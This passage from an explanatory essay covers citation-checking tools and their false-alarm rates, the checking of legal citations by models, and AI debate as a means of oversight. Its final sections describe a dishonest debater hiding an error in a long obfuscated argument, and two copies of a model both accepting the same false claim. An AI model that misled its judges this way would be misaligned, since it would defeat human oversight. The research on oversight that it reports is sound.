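A reference with a perfect title but only half its authors right scores 100 − 25 = 75, before further deductions for specific faults. The tool never compares the source with the sentence that cites it.

Such checks are cheap. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference with RefChecker for about four cents per paper. The larger cost is the time people spend on false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* compared five tools on 104 references, which the researchers had checked by hand:

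| Tool | Bad references caught, out of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, and the "bad" ones included real works with wrong details. Nearly a third were bad, far more than in most papers. If 1% of 1,000 references were bad and RefChecker made errors at the same rates, it would catch about ten bad references and wrongly flag about 500 good ones. Looking up the flagged references at two minutes each would take 17 hours, about half the time needed to check all 1,000 by hand.

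The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2, now superseded, flagged nearly half of all legitimate citations as hallucinated.

A citation lookup can flag real references as untraceable. The first version of an audit of 50 survey papers about language models reported that 17% of the citations could not be traced. İlter (2026) corrected the audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* and found that none of the 939 flagged citations was fabricated. The software had copied extra text into identifiers, which made valid ones fail, and had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers.

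The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012. The original program had raised hundreds of false alarms and missed most of the 13, because nine were in papers it had failed to read. Nine of the 13 combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and an automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of those nine.

A conference can reduce the harm from false alarms by having people check each alarm before rejecting a paper, as ACL did. If a program rejected papers automatically, many authors would have papers rejected because the program misread a PDF.

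### When the source exists but doesn't support the claim

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well models check legal citations. They planted errors in excerpts from federal appeal briefs that lawyers filed before 2022, and they added case summaries written by language models. The best system, an agent built on GPT-5, could search legal databases and the web.

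In an earlier run, which Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, describe, the agent caught every nonexistent case and 97.1% of citations that paired one case's name with another's reference number. A database lookup is enough for both. Other errors require the text of the decision, and the final paper reports these detection rates:

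| Planted error | Caught by the GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|
| One or two words of a quotation changed | 95.2% |
| Holding misrepresented | 83.2% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% |

The rate for page numbers is low partly because free databases often omit the official numbering. Many decisions are also available only by subscription, which limits both free tools and people without lawyers.

Overall, the agent caught 84.4% of the errors, with an F1 score of 55.0%. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of objections that are correct, which implies that only about 41% of the agent's objections were correct. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real mistakes in the original briefs. In one brief, the agent noticed that the lawyers had cited volume 216 of a series of court reports instead of volume 276. The agent took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, so this check takes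 much more work than a lookup.

Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen documents at or before filing. This could be fairer than expecting an opponent to find the errors, because the court would bear the cost and the filer could correct an honest mistake early. Because screening produces false alarms, a clerk would have to confirm each objection.

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) made the task easier by giving each model the full text of a decision and one short claim about it. The model had to say whether the decision supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. The 3,396 claims were about decisions by New York's highest court, and most had been altered to be wrong. One kind of alteration reversed the outcome, and another added a plausible precedent that the decision never cites.

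The best models were right up to 97% of the time. At that rate, a model checking 27 citations would get all of them right only 44% of the time if its errors were independent. Demir and Canbaz also found that models had more trouble recognizing missing support than contradictions, and that invented precedents caused the largest drop in performance. A checker can show a contradiction by pointing to a sentence in the decision, but has no such sentence to point to when support is missing.

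Even a correct verdict of "supported" leaves open whether the decision, or an older one it relies on, is still good law.

### Quotations that a judge can trust

Unlike a random check, an opponent can concentrate on the premise that matters most. Researchers have tried to use this advantage in debates between AI systems, where two models argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides.

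Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested such debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a passage that the judge could not see. A program compared every quotation with the passage and marked exact matches as verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

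The quotation check does roughly what QED's third and fourth tests do. It would have exposed the invented *National Steel* quotation in *Lacey*. But a debater can still quote a real sentence out of context, and the judge then depends on the opponent to supply the context. The check also worked because everyone knew which passage the debate was about. A lawyer can cite any published decision, so a court would need a complete database of decisions to run the same check.

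### Flaws that neither side can locate

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a weakness of debate in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can give an argument so long that the honest debater can't find the error in it, despite knowing there must be one.

Suppose the argument has 100 premises, exactly one of them is false, and the honest debater has no idea which. Each premise is then 99% likely to be true, and a judge who examines one at random will find nothing wrong 99% of the time. This is like a lottery in which each ticket will probably lose but one must win. The dishonest debater may not know where the error is either, so questioning that debater might not expose it.

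An invented court case is easier to deal with because the opponent can search for its name. Premises that no source settles are a more serious problem. For example, the specialists who refereed the proof could neither prove nor refute ProofCouncil's claim about matroids.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose different rules for debate. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

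In the example, the estimator can put each premise at 99% and still doubt the conclusion. A prover who doesn't know where the error is will have trouble showing that any particular estimate is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that these rules reward honesty, but only for claims with a stable argument, one that still works if the probabilities change slightly. An argument with a long chain of essential premises may not be stable, because a 1% doubt about each of 100 premises is enough to remove any guarantee for the conclusion.

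Experiments give debate some support. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed factual claims more accurately after hearing two opposing models than after hearing one. But in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed only about 52% of the time when the supervised system was 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess.

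Courts have relied on opponents to challenge each other's claims for centuries. Most of the failures in the cases above were simpler than obfuscation. The opposing lawyers in the Mississippi fee dispute and in *Torres* could have exposed the fake cases within minutes by searching for their names, but none did so in time.

Debate experiments avoid this failure by giving both models the relevant text and a reward for winning. AI opponents can also search with little effort. But two copies of the same model may both treat the same false claim as true, and then neither has a reason to challenge it.
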